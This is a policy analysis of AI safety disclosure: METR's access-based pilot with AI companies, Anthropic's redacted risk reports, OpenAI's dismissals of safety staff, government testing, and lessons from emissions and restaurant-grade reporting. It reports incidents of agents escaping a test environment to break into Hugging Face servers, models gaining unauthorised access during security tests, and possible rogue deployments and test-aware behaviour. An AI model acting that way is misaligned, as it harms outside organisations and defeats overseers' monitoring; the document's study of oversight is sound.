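METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges as well as what the companies told METR. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, a collaboration that an Anthropic employee had proposed separately. The researcher found weaknesses, though METR thought they would be very hard for current models to exploit.

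METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept it running through a determined effort to shut it down.

The second half of that conclusion depended heavily on access. Someone who tests only public models can show that AI is capable of something dangerous, but can't set an upper limit on the danger, because a company may be using a stronger model internally. METR says its access let it state such a limit without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The companies also told METR enough about how their models were built for it to conclude that the models had to write out their reasoning on hard problems. This made it more likely that a company could catch bad behavior by reading the reasoning.

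Part of the case still depended on what the companies told METR. They said they had not deliberately trained their models to make the reasoning look legible, which is hard for an outsider to confirm. METR also had to trust each company about which of its models was the most capable.

A company may also be unaware of something an evaluator needs to know. METR's assessment took into account that some things had not been observed, such as agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial tests. The value of such evidence depends on how well the companies searched. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed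 some. The company noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic could not have told METR about this incident during the pilot because it did not yet know about it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The outside review helped before METR had read anything, because preparing for it made Anthropic check its own records.

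### What the pilot's terms do to its conclusions

METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and disclosed several terms that favored the companies.

Most importantly, a company could leave without any public notice until it had approved non-public information for the report. Only METR and the companies concerned would know if a fifth company had started and left. Suppose (with invented numbers) that five companies join and METR finds a serious failure at one of them. If that company leaves before giving that approval, METR publishes a report on four companies without such a failure, and readers never learn that one in five had one.

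The companies' right to leave weakens METR's finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment hard to shut down much more than its finding that they could start a small one. The second finding would still hold if another company had left. But the first applies only to companies that stayed, and a company with much weaker controls would have had a good reason to leave. The right to leave may also have given companies more influence over what was redacted, since METR would lose a company's information if that company left.

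METR let companies redact or anonymize non-public facts about themselves, and noted this only when it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a specific note. This probably did little to weaken the main conclusions, because the missing details pointed the same way, but it makes METR's reasoning harder to check. It also means readers can't treat the report as a full account of any other subject. For example, how quickly a company reads its monitoring alerts might barely affect METR's overall judgment, but it could matter a lot to a regulator deciding what to require.

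METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Although careful evaluators often drop weak claims, METR gave this as an example of how its need for good relationships with companies had affected its work. It did not mention dropping flattering claims for the same reason. If it was stricter with criticism than with praise, the report makes the companies look slightly better run than the evidence suggested. The finding about agents should be less affected, because the missing claims were not very relevant to it.

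Finally, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. A regulator therefore can't use the report to decide which of the four to inspect first. The lack of comparisons also removes much of the incentive behind unraveling, since a company with excellent safeguards gains little from disclosing them if nobody can tell it from a mediocre one. But a company that expected to come last in a ranking would probably have refused to take part. METR may have had to choose between comparing a few confident companies and describing a larger group in general terms.

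### Anthropic's public and private evidence

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which usually argue that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to non-public material, so readers can compare the company's public case with what an outsider concluded from more evidence.

In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed people about how they used the model, but METR thought the results were weak evidence because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic's summary also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do research in important fields. Anthropic's conclusion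 was therefore probably right, but readers couldn't have established that from its report.

The next major review concerned misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that this risk was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

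The outside testers read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring, even if every published sentence was accurate.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and details of a monitoring failure could plausibly do so. But withholding them can also mislead readers. The review offers a partial solution, because METR could publish the direction of the error without the examples. It is useful for a regulator to know that monitoring is somewhat worse than it looks, and this gives an attacker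 very little help.

Seeing private evidence doesn't always make an evaluator more critical. Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report with METR, which found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

The public and private versions differed more subtly on research speed. Anthropic's public report in August called the speedup from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

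Work that would once have taken a year takes about six months at a factor of two, and about three days longer at 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was defensible because it matched its central estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3. Anthropic may have emphasized that the estimate was below two because that was more comfortable, or it may just have been summarising, but the effect on readers is the same either way.

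In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published this review alongside a deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

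| METR's work | What METR saw | What companies could do to the text | What the public version lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies | Internal models, raw reasoning and non-public facts | Redact or anonymize their own non-public facts | Some supporting details, without a note for each |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | Nothing that METR had written and Anthropic then redacted |
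| Research speed assessment, November | Anthropic's private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public facts, with METR free to disclose that it had happened | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic had the most power over the October review and redacted none of it, but that review was relatively lightweight and relied on one document. METR had seen much more in November, so there was more to withhold.

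Heavy redaction still makes an evaluator's work hard to judge. Before the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She points out that if an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated well, and companies can more easily choose a friendly evaluator. She also thinks that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so outside investigators should produce new evidence instead of checking existing claims.

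Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the danger in Ding's model, where a public warning leads a rival to speed up. A company would also want to remove such information for ordinary commercial reasons, and an outsider can't tell from the redacted text which consideration mattered more. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, which makes it more important for other scientists to see it, because they might interpret it differently.

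### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, also took part.

In September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given investigators data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused any requests. When Representative Greg Casar asked for the logs, OpenAI referred him partly to the METR and Redwood assessments. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. A company can therefore offer the findings of a voluntary investigation in place of the raw evidence, which is a problem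 if the investigators received only part of that evidence.

On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

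Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, the three denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors.

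OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

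The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Both could be partly true in Korbak's case, since a company might object to what an employee told an evaluator, or to how he sent it, and see this purely as a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling how sensitive information leaves the company, and three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. But OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't check its account either.

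The effect on future evaluations may be the same whichever account is right. An outside evaluator needs employees to explain what a log means, mention a relevant file that nobody requested, or point out that a chart leaves something out. Much of the case for voluntary access rests on this kind of help. An employee who believes a colleague lost his job over contact with METR has a reason to answer only the exact question asked. The evaluator would still get accurate answers and might not notice the change. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, agreed before an investigation starts, would protect employees and the company's secrets.

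### Testing by the American and British governments

CAISI, the American testing center, gets its access through agreements with individual developers. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after a model's release and joint research on capabilities and security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may reduce or remove a model's safeguards before testing, which lets testers measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards, rather than how often the safeguards make it refuse.

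Anthropic and OpenAI signed earlier agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A change of government can therefore change what the testers look for, even if developers are just as willing to cooperate, so a lack of findings on some danger may only mean that CAISI stopped testing for it.

Much less is public about the results, and CAISI has announced no rule for when it will publish them. If it publishes only some of its evaluations, readers can't tell whether those are typical.

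The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a government tester can publish findings that embarrass a developer. Anthropic provided Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards it uses on models for general release, and AISI gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published these results on August 4, 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and another AISI report followed in October.

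The published figures include the number of runs as well as the number of failures, so readers can calculate a failure rate of about 21%. This rate comes from one exercise, with safeguards off and internet access deliberately switched on, so it is weak evidence of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. AISI contributed to the harm by allowing internet access, which was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. It has since ended that practice.

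According to an earlier letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026), AISI disclosed on the same day that agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real accounts and services. Two actions can't be compared directly with nine runs, so these figures don't show that OpenAI's model was safer. A fair comparison would need the same unit, the same exercise and the number of attempts.

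Neither CAISI nor AISI is a regulator. If either suspects that a developer hasn't shared a stronger model or a worse result, it can ask for it but can't issue a subpoena. Voluntary agreements also give them no power over developers that never sign.

Even full cooperation can't guarantee valid results, because a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that this may be more common than the company believes.

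### Evaluators who need the companies

METR's partner companies give it access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage, for its evaluations, research and engineering. One reader commented beneath METR's summary of the pilot that the "evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". If a company withdrew, it would lose some credibility, but METR would lose the subject of its work.

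In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, citing bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Anthropic began giving METR such access in October. Under Anthropic's independence criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

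*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not really independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

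The comparison with bank supervisors is the weakest part of Amodei's proposal, because the law gives supervisors their access and a bank can't end it when they find something awkward. METR's main sanction is publication, and the terms of each engagement limit what it can publish.

However, METR has also criticized Anthropic. It called one risk report far from adequate, concluded that the company's monitoring was worse than it looked, and suggested that a warning threshold might already have been crossed. These criticisms are fairly strong evidence of independence, because they could have damaged a relationship that METR needs. They don't show how many other criticisms METR softened or left out, and METR says it left out some in the pilot.

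In its May, October and November reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Access changed METR's view of why the risk was low and how far the company could prove it. Knowing the reason is useful to a regulator because good safeguards could justify lasting confidence, whereas limited capabilities justify it only temporarily. This difference could not have been found from the scorecards of published safety frameworks, since it depends on evidence that companies don't publish.

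Access also affects which company looks worst. Anthropic has invited METR to review its risk reports several times, so METR has had far more opportunity to criticize it than a company that never asks for a review. xAI is not among the four companies in the pilot's report, so the report contains no direct evidence about how xAI monitors its internal agents. A reader who judged companies by counting documented faults would probably think worse of Anthropic, and xAI would benefit from having shown METR less.

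## Evidence from the change to mandatory reporting

A law that made every developer report would remove the advantage xAI gains by showing outsiders less. Such a law can make more firms visible, make their reports more accurate, and change what they do, but one effect can occur without the others. For example, a factory that kept its emissions secret might start reporting them honestly and go on polluting as before. The AI laws are very new, so most of the measured evidence comes from other industries.

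### Power plants whose emissions became easy to find

Starting in 2010, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program required American facilities that emitted more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions to the EPA, which published the figures on a searchable website. The program set no limit on emissions, but unlike the voluntary 1605(b) registry, it did not let a firm report only its best projects.

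*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) examines about 2,000 coal, oil and gas power plants from 2004 to 2018. Before the program, plants of every size already reported their emissions to the government, and the public could obtain the data with a lot of searching and cleaning. The program revealed few new facts about the plants it covered, but it made existing data much easier to find and compare. Plants outside the program, mostly smaller ones, were the comparison group.

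After the program began, covered plants' emission rates (carbon dioxide per unit of electricity) fell by about 7% relative to those of exempt plants. The drop was about 10% at plants owned by publicly traded companies, which is consistent with pressure from shareholders. Yang and colleagues found a drop of only about 4% when they estimated emissions from the fuel plants burned instead of using reported emissions. The fuel data cover fewer years, which may explain the gap, but some plants may also have lowered their reported emissions more than their actual emissions.

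Cheap natural gas is an alternative explanation. Covered plants that burned coal or oil became much more likely than exempt ones to switch fuels. Yang and colleagues doubt that gas prices explain this, because plants just above and just below the 25,000-ton line should respond to them in the same way. But their main comparison also includes plants far from the line, from huge coal plants to small ones that hardly run, and cheap gas may have affected the huge ones more.

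Companies that owned both covered and exempt plants raised emission rates at the exempt ones by 25% to 56%. This may add little to total emissions. Suppose a covered plant emits 900,000 tons a year and an exempt one 9,000. If both keep producing the same amount of electricity, a 7% cut in the first plant's emission rate saves 63,000 tons, while a 40% rise in the second's adds 3,600. The increase matters more for what readers learn, because someone who saw only the covered plant's emissions would overestimate the company's improvement. An AI law that covered only the largest models would similarly let developers do risky work with smaller ones.

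*Under Pressure* (Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, 2022) looked at the worldwide emissions of whole companies, which would include any pollution moved to exempt plants. Companies subject to the program improved their carbon intensity more than other companies did, but they did not reduce their total emissions as much. The data include estimates for companies that did not report, so the result is less precise than one based on plant records. Still, it suggests that the program made companies more efficient but did not lower their total emissions.

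### Volunteers who learned where they stood

A mandate can also affect firms that were already disclosing. From 2013, Britain required publicly listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Grewal's *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting* studied British companies that had published their emissions before they had to. Their emissions fell by 11.8% relative to those of foreign companies that also disclosed voluntarily but faced no new rule. A comparison with private British companies, which the rule did not cover, gave similar results.

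Grewal's explanation is that the volunteers had been comparing themselves with the wrong group. Suppose ten companies publish their emissions and one of them is the third cleanest. A new law then requires ten more companies to publish, and eight of them are cleaner than that company, so it falls to 11th out of 20. Grewal found that volunteers whose rank worsened made larger cuts afterwards, especially if they thought emissions could damage their reputation. Volunteers in heavily polluting industries also cut more, perhaps because they expected a carbon tax or other regulation to follow.

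If a volunteer's rank worsened, some companies that had stayed silent must have been cleaner than that volunteer. So their silence was not the sign of especially high emissions that unraveling would predict. Even if the volunteers' reports were all accurate, they could have given a false picture of which companies were clean. A scorecard that ranks AI developers mainly on what they choose to publish could be wrong in the same way.

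### Grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County allows a rarer comparison, between mandatory and voluntary disclosure of the same information at the same time. After a television report on dirty kitchens, the county began grading restaurants in January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors gave every restaurant a card showing its grade. Some cities in the county quickly required restaurants to display the card, while others left it optional for months.

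*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie 2003) reports that restaurant hygiene scores rose by 5.3% where displaying grade cards was compulsory and 3.9% where it was optional. The gap was only about one point out of 100, and it was not statistically significant in one of the alternative models. This might mean that a standard card is enough to make firms disclose voluntarily, an effect known as unraveling, or that restaurants in cities without the rule were preparing for it, since most cities adopted it within the year. Jin and Leslie warn against treating the result as strong evidence for or against unraveling. AI companies that signed commitments while legislators were debating binding rules may also have been preparing for those rules.

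Customers' behavior differed more. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Where it was optional, revenue rose by 3.3% at A restaurants, and those with a B or C did not do measurably worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that low scorers benefited from customers' confusion. News coverage had emphasized that display was compulsory, so a customer who saw no card might not have guessed that the restaurant was hiding one.

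The county's raw figures exaggerate the improvement. Average scores rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 at the end of 1998, but Jin and Leslie attribute about eight points of this to a change in scoring in July 1997 and two more to another change in March 1998. That leaves 4.4 points for compulsory grade cards. Inspectors might also have become more lenient once a low score could drive away a restaurant's customers. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (2020), a later study of the same inspections, argues that seemingly minor design choices can encourage regulators to serve the businesses they oversee. With a cut-off at 90, for instance, one extra point is valuable to a restaurant that would otherwise score 89, and easy for an inspector to grant.

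To check whether kitchens really were cleaner, Jin and Leslie examined hospital records and found that food poisoning admissions had fallen by 20%. This result influenced policy in many cities, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that it was unreliable. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and illness was already declining. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found an apparent effect of almost the same size.

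In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the fall in illness relative to the rest of California, but agreed that it was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. Los Angeles's grades could also have changed behavior in neighboring counties, but Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether they could have cut illness by 20% across the whole region. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The grades therefore clearly made more information visible and probably changed where people ate, but how much cleaner the kitchens became is uncertain.

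Accuracy is the least studied of the three effects. Britain made it a crime to put false information in the annual report, and the EPA checked power plants' figures in several steps, so both had ways to deter errors. But these studies mainly measured what firms did, so they can't show how many false reports a penalty prevented.

### What the AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, and the EU's AI Act regulates the makers of general-purpose models. All four require developers to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents to the government. The three states also require developers to publish a safety framework. The comparison below draws on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS.

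| Law | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as California |
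| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with some duties for outside evaluators | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Required |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Makers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, or that the EU's AI Office designates | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Optional under the Act; the code requires it, with exceptions |

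SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. A large developer must publish a framework and send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, the subject of METR's pilot. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law. New York's law applies from January 1, 2027. It provides for an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

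The EU's duties for developers began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them for violations until August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, that would be €600 million, so a single violation could cost far more in Europe than in California. Developers can show compliance with the Act by following the voluntary code of practice, which lets them skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if they can't find suitable experts.

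California's arrangements for checking what companies report are much weaker. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that favors stronger rules, points out that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The attorney general would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Both can be right, since a law can be a sensible first step even if the reports it requires go largely unchecked.

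Outsiders also have difficulty telling which companies the American laws cover, because coverage depends on how much computing power a developer used. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 counted only three models above California's threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About 15 more were between the European and Californian thresholds. A developer that keeps its training details secret may be covered without appearing in such estimates. A dangerous model can also fall below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53's threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack than American ones. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

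### The first year under SB 53

So far, the public can see more of what companies promise than of what they report. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal risk assessments and employees' reports from the state's public records law, according to the bill text. The state's emergency services office won't start publishing anonymized summaries of incidents until 2027. Outsiders therefore can't yet count the reports or judge whether companies are filing them.

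The summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic would be a natural test of mandatory reporting, but the companies could argue that these were not critical safety incidents, which SB 53 defines narrowly, mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. If the summaries show few incidents, companies may have had few, left some unreported or read the definition narrowly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

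Changes to developers' frameworks provide a little evidence of the law's effect. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework but requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In 2025, before the law applied, xAI and Google DeepMind weakened theirs without a clear explanation. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it published a long explanation. This is what one would expect if the law worked, but Anthropic might well have explained itself anyway, and the law did not prevent it from dropping the promise.

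The July 2026 AI Safety Index doesn't show an obvious improvement either. Four of the eight companies it had graded before received lower grades, even though SB 53 had been in force for six months. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, since the index covers many practices that SB 53 doesn't regulate, and grades might have fallen further without the law.

It is too early for a study of SB 53 like the one on power plants, and such a study will be difficult to design. Los Angeles restaurants faced different rules in different cities, but a frontier developer usually sells the same model in every state. If Illinois makes a company hire outside testers, the results will be relevant to users in California too, so Californians won't be a useful comparison group. Researchers might instead compare models just above and below the computing threshold, but there are few of them, and developers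 can choose which side of the threshold their models fall on.

### How voluntary practice becomes law

The laws that passed mostly resemble what leading companies were already doing. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. SB 53 dropped both requirements. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found that the most demanding American bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* says much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow.

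Legislators added a requirement for outside testing to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill originally included the requirement too, but it was dropped after fierce opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the Californian law.

Basing a law on voluntary practice has advantages. Legislators know that at least some companies can comply, and a company that already does the work has less reason to oppose the law. The law also covers competitors that had been saving money by doing less. But the volunteers influence what everyone has to report. For instance, none of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored promised to let outside evaluators publish without suppression, so a law modelled on those frameworks would omit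 that protection.

Laws can still require more than companies already do. Illinois kept compulsory outside testing. In November 2026, after the hacking incidents, a report for Newsom recommended state-set safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, but they revive an idea that CSIS had described as losing support only months earlier. A visible accident may do more than a voluntary program to change what legislators will accept.

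Congress has been slower, and as of early December 2026, neither the FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal on the most capable models, nor any rival bill had become law. In March, the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would override state AI laws. An executive order in June created only a voluntary program for testing models before release. If Congress overrides the state laws soon, it will act before anyone knows whether they worked. A federal law could preserve the evidence needed to find out by keeping the same reporting requirements.

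### Two objections to compulsory reports

Critics of mandates worry that companies will respond with boilerplate that could describe any of their competitors. SB 53 may encourage this, because a company that can be punished for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Jin, Luca and Martin's experiments also showed that people can hide bad news in a long report even when they have to tell the truth.

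A standard reporting format is part of the answer. Power plants' data were public before 2010, and emission rates seem to have responded once the data became easy to use. Similarly, a restaurant that has to post a letter grade can't hide a bad one in a long report. But carbon dioxide has an agreed unit, whereas experts often disagree about how to measure the safety of an AI model. A single letter grade could also make developers concentrate on whatever earns the grade. A standard format is therefore more promising for simple facts, such as which tests a company ran and how many times the model failed, than for an overall verdict.

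The second objection is that companies will test less if they have to publish what they find, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. The studies of emissions and restaurants don't test this prediction, because power plants and restaurants had much less control over what was found out than an AI developer has. Power plants already had to record their fuel use, and Los Angeles County inspected every restaurant itself, so owners could not avoid a bad grade by avoiding inspection.

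Developers also have reasons to keep testing under mandatory reporting, such as finding faults they can repair before selling a model. These reasons are weaker for tests of rare, catastrophic risks, which customers seldom ask about. Researchers could check whether mandatory reporting discourages such tests by counting how many each developer reported for comparable models before and after a law took effect. A drop would suggest that it does, although the developer may instead have replaced several old tests with one better one.

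### Moving from a pilot to a duty

A regulator that wants to replace a voluntary pilot with a legal duty could take six steps. The order matters because the later ones depend on information from the earlier ones.

Mandatory reporting should start with a common template. For each test, developers might report the model version, the safeguards in place, and the numbers of attempts and failures. The UK AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos 5 already gave both numbers. Britain's carbon rule similarly specified how companies should calculate emissions and made them report a ratio, such as emissions per pound of sales. The evidence for templates is fairly good where a quantity is easy to define. For AI, a regulator would have to revise the template as tests improved, but it could keep a few questions unchanged so that readers could compare answers over time.

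Next, the regulator needs a baseline from all firms, including those that refused to join the pilot. Without one, nobody can tell whether the later rule made firms safer. Yang and colleagues could estimate the effect of the power plant program only because the government had older data on both covered and exempt plants. Grewal's comparison likewise relied on emissions figures that companies had published before Britain's rule. Regulators could collect the baseline confidentially for six months or a year before penalties began. California did not do this before SB 53, so the scorecards from 2024 and 2025 are the nearest substitute.

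Once the baseline exists, random audits can check whether reports are complete. Los Angeles made about two surprise inspections of each restaurant a year. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could audit all of them and choose at random which records to examine. Suppose a company ran 40 safety tests in a year and its report left out four that had bad results. An auditor who picked ten of the 40 at random would have a 70% chance of finding at least one omission. With five, the chance would be 43%. The auditor would need a full list of tests, perhaps from the company's computing logs, because a list that the company wrote for the audit could omit the same four.

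California is starting to create the auditors. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A California Assembly analysis of a version of SB 813 described separate standards for legal compliance and for safety beyond the minimum, and procedures for suspending an auditor. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the standards as the first of their kind in the country. But according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the register doesn't have to be fully running until January 1, 2029. Until then, a regulator that wanted audits would have to find other qualified auditors.

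The next step should be to require testing, because an audit can find hidden results but not the results of tests that were never run. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The case for this step is mainly theoretical, since no study here measures how much disclosure laws reduce AI testing. A fixed list of compulsory tests also leaves gaps, as Polinsky and Shavell's examples of bicycle brakes and mattresses show. A regulator could reduce these gaps by requiring a few standard tests and letting an outside evaluator choose others, which would also make it harder for developers to prepare only for the tests on the list.

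Better evidence supports protecting candid reports. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, facilities that reported their own violations in return for lower penalties later had fewer accidental releases, especially if they had clean records. An AI regulator could also lower penalties for developers that promptly report and fix a problem, while excluding serious harm and repeated violations, as the EPA did. This encourages reporting only if concealment is likely to be discovered and the penalty for it is large enough, which is one reason to have audits first.

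Employees need protection too, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals showed. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. New York removed such protections from its bill. Confidentiality also has a drawback, because permanent secrecy would have prevented Toffel and Short's study of the EPA's policy. An AI regulator could keep a report secret until the developer fixed the problem, then publish it or at least an anonymized version.

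The last step is to publish when developers leave voluntary arrangements, since they will still take part in some after a law begins. METR's pilot let companies leave without public notice. The CFPB, by contrast, announced that Upstart had asked to end its no-action letter and explained why. Under the greenhouse gas program, a plant could stop reporting only after its emissions had stayed below 25,000 tons for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three, so readers could tell why it had disappeared from the data.

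No study compares similar programs with and without published exits, so the case for publishing exits rests mostly on logic. But it would take little effort. A notice could include the date, whether the company or the regulator ended the arrangement, and any unfinished tests. None of this would reveal a trade secret, and a regulator could then decide whether to use its legal powers to finish the tests.
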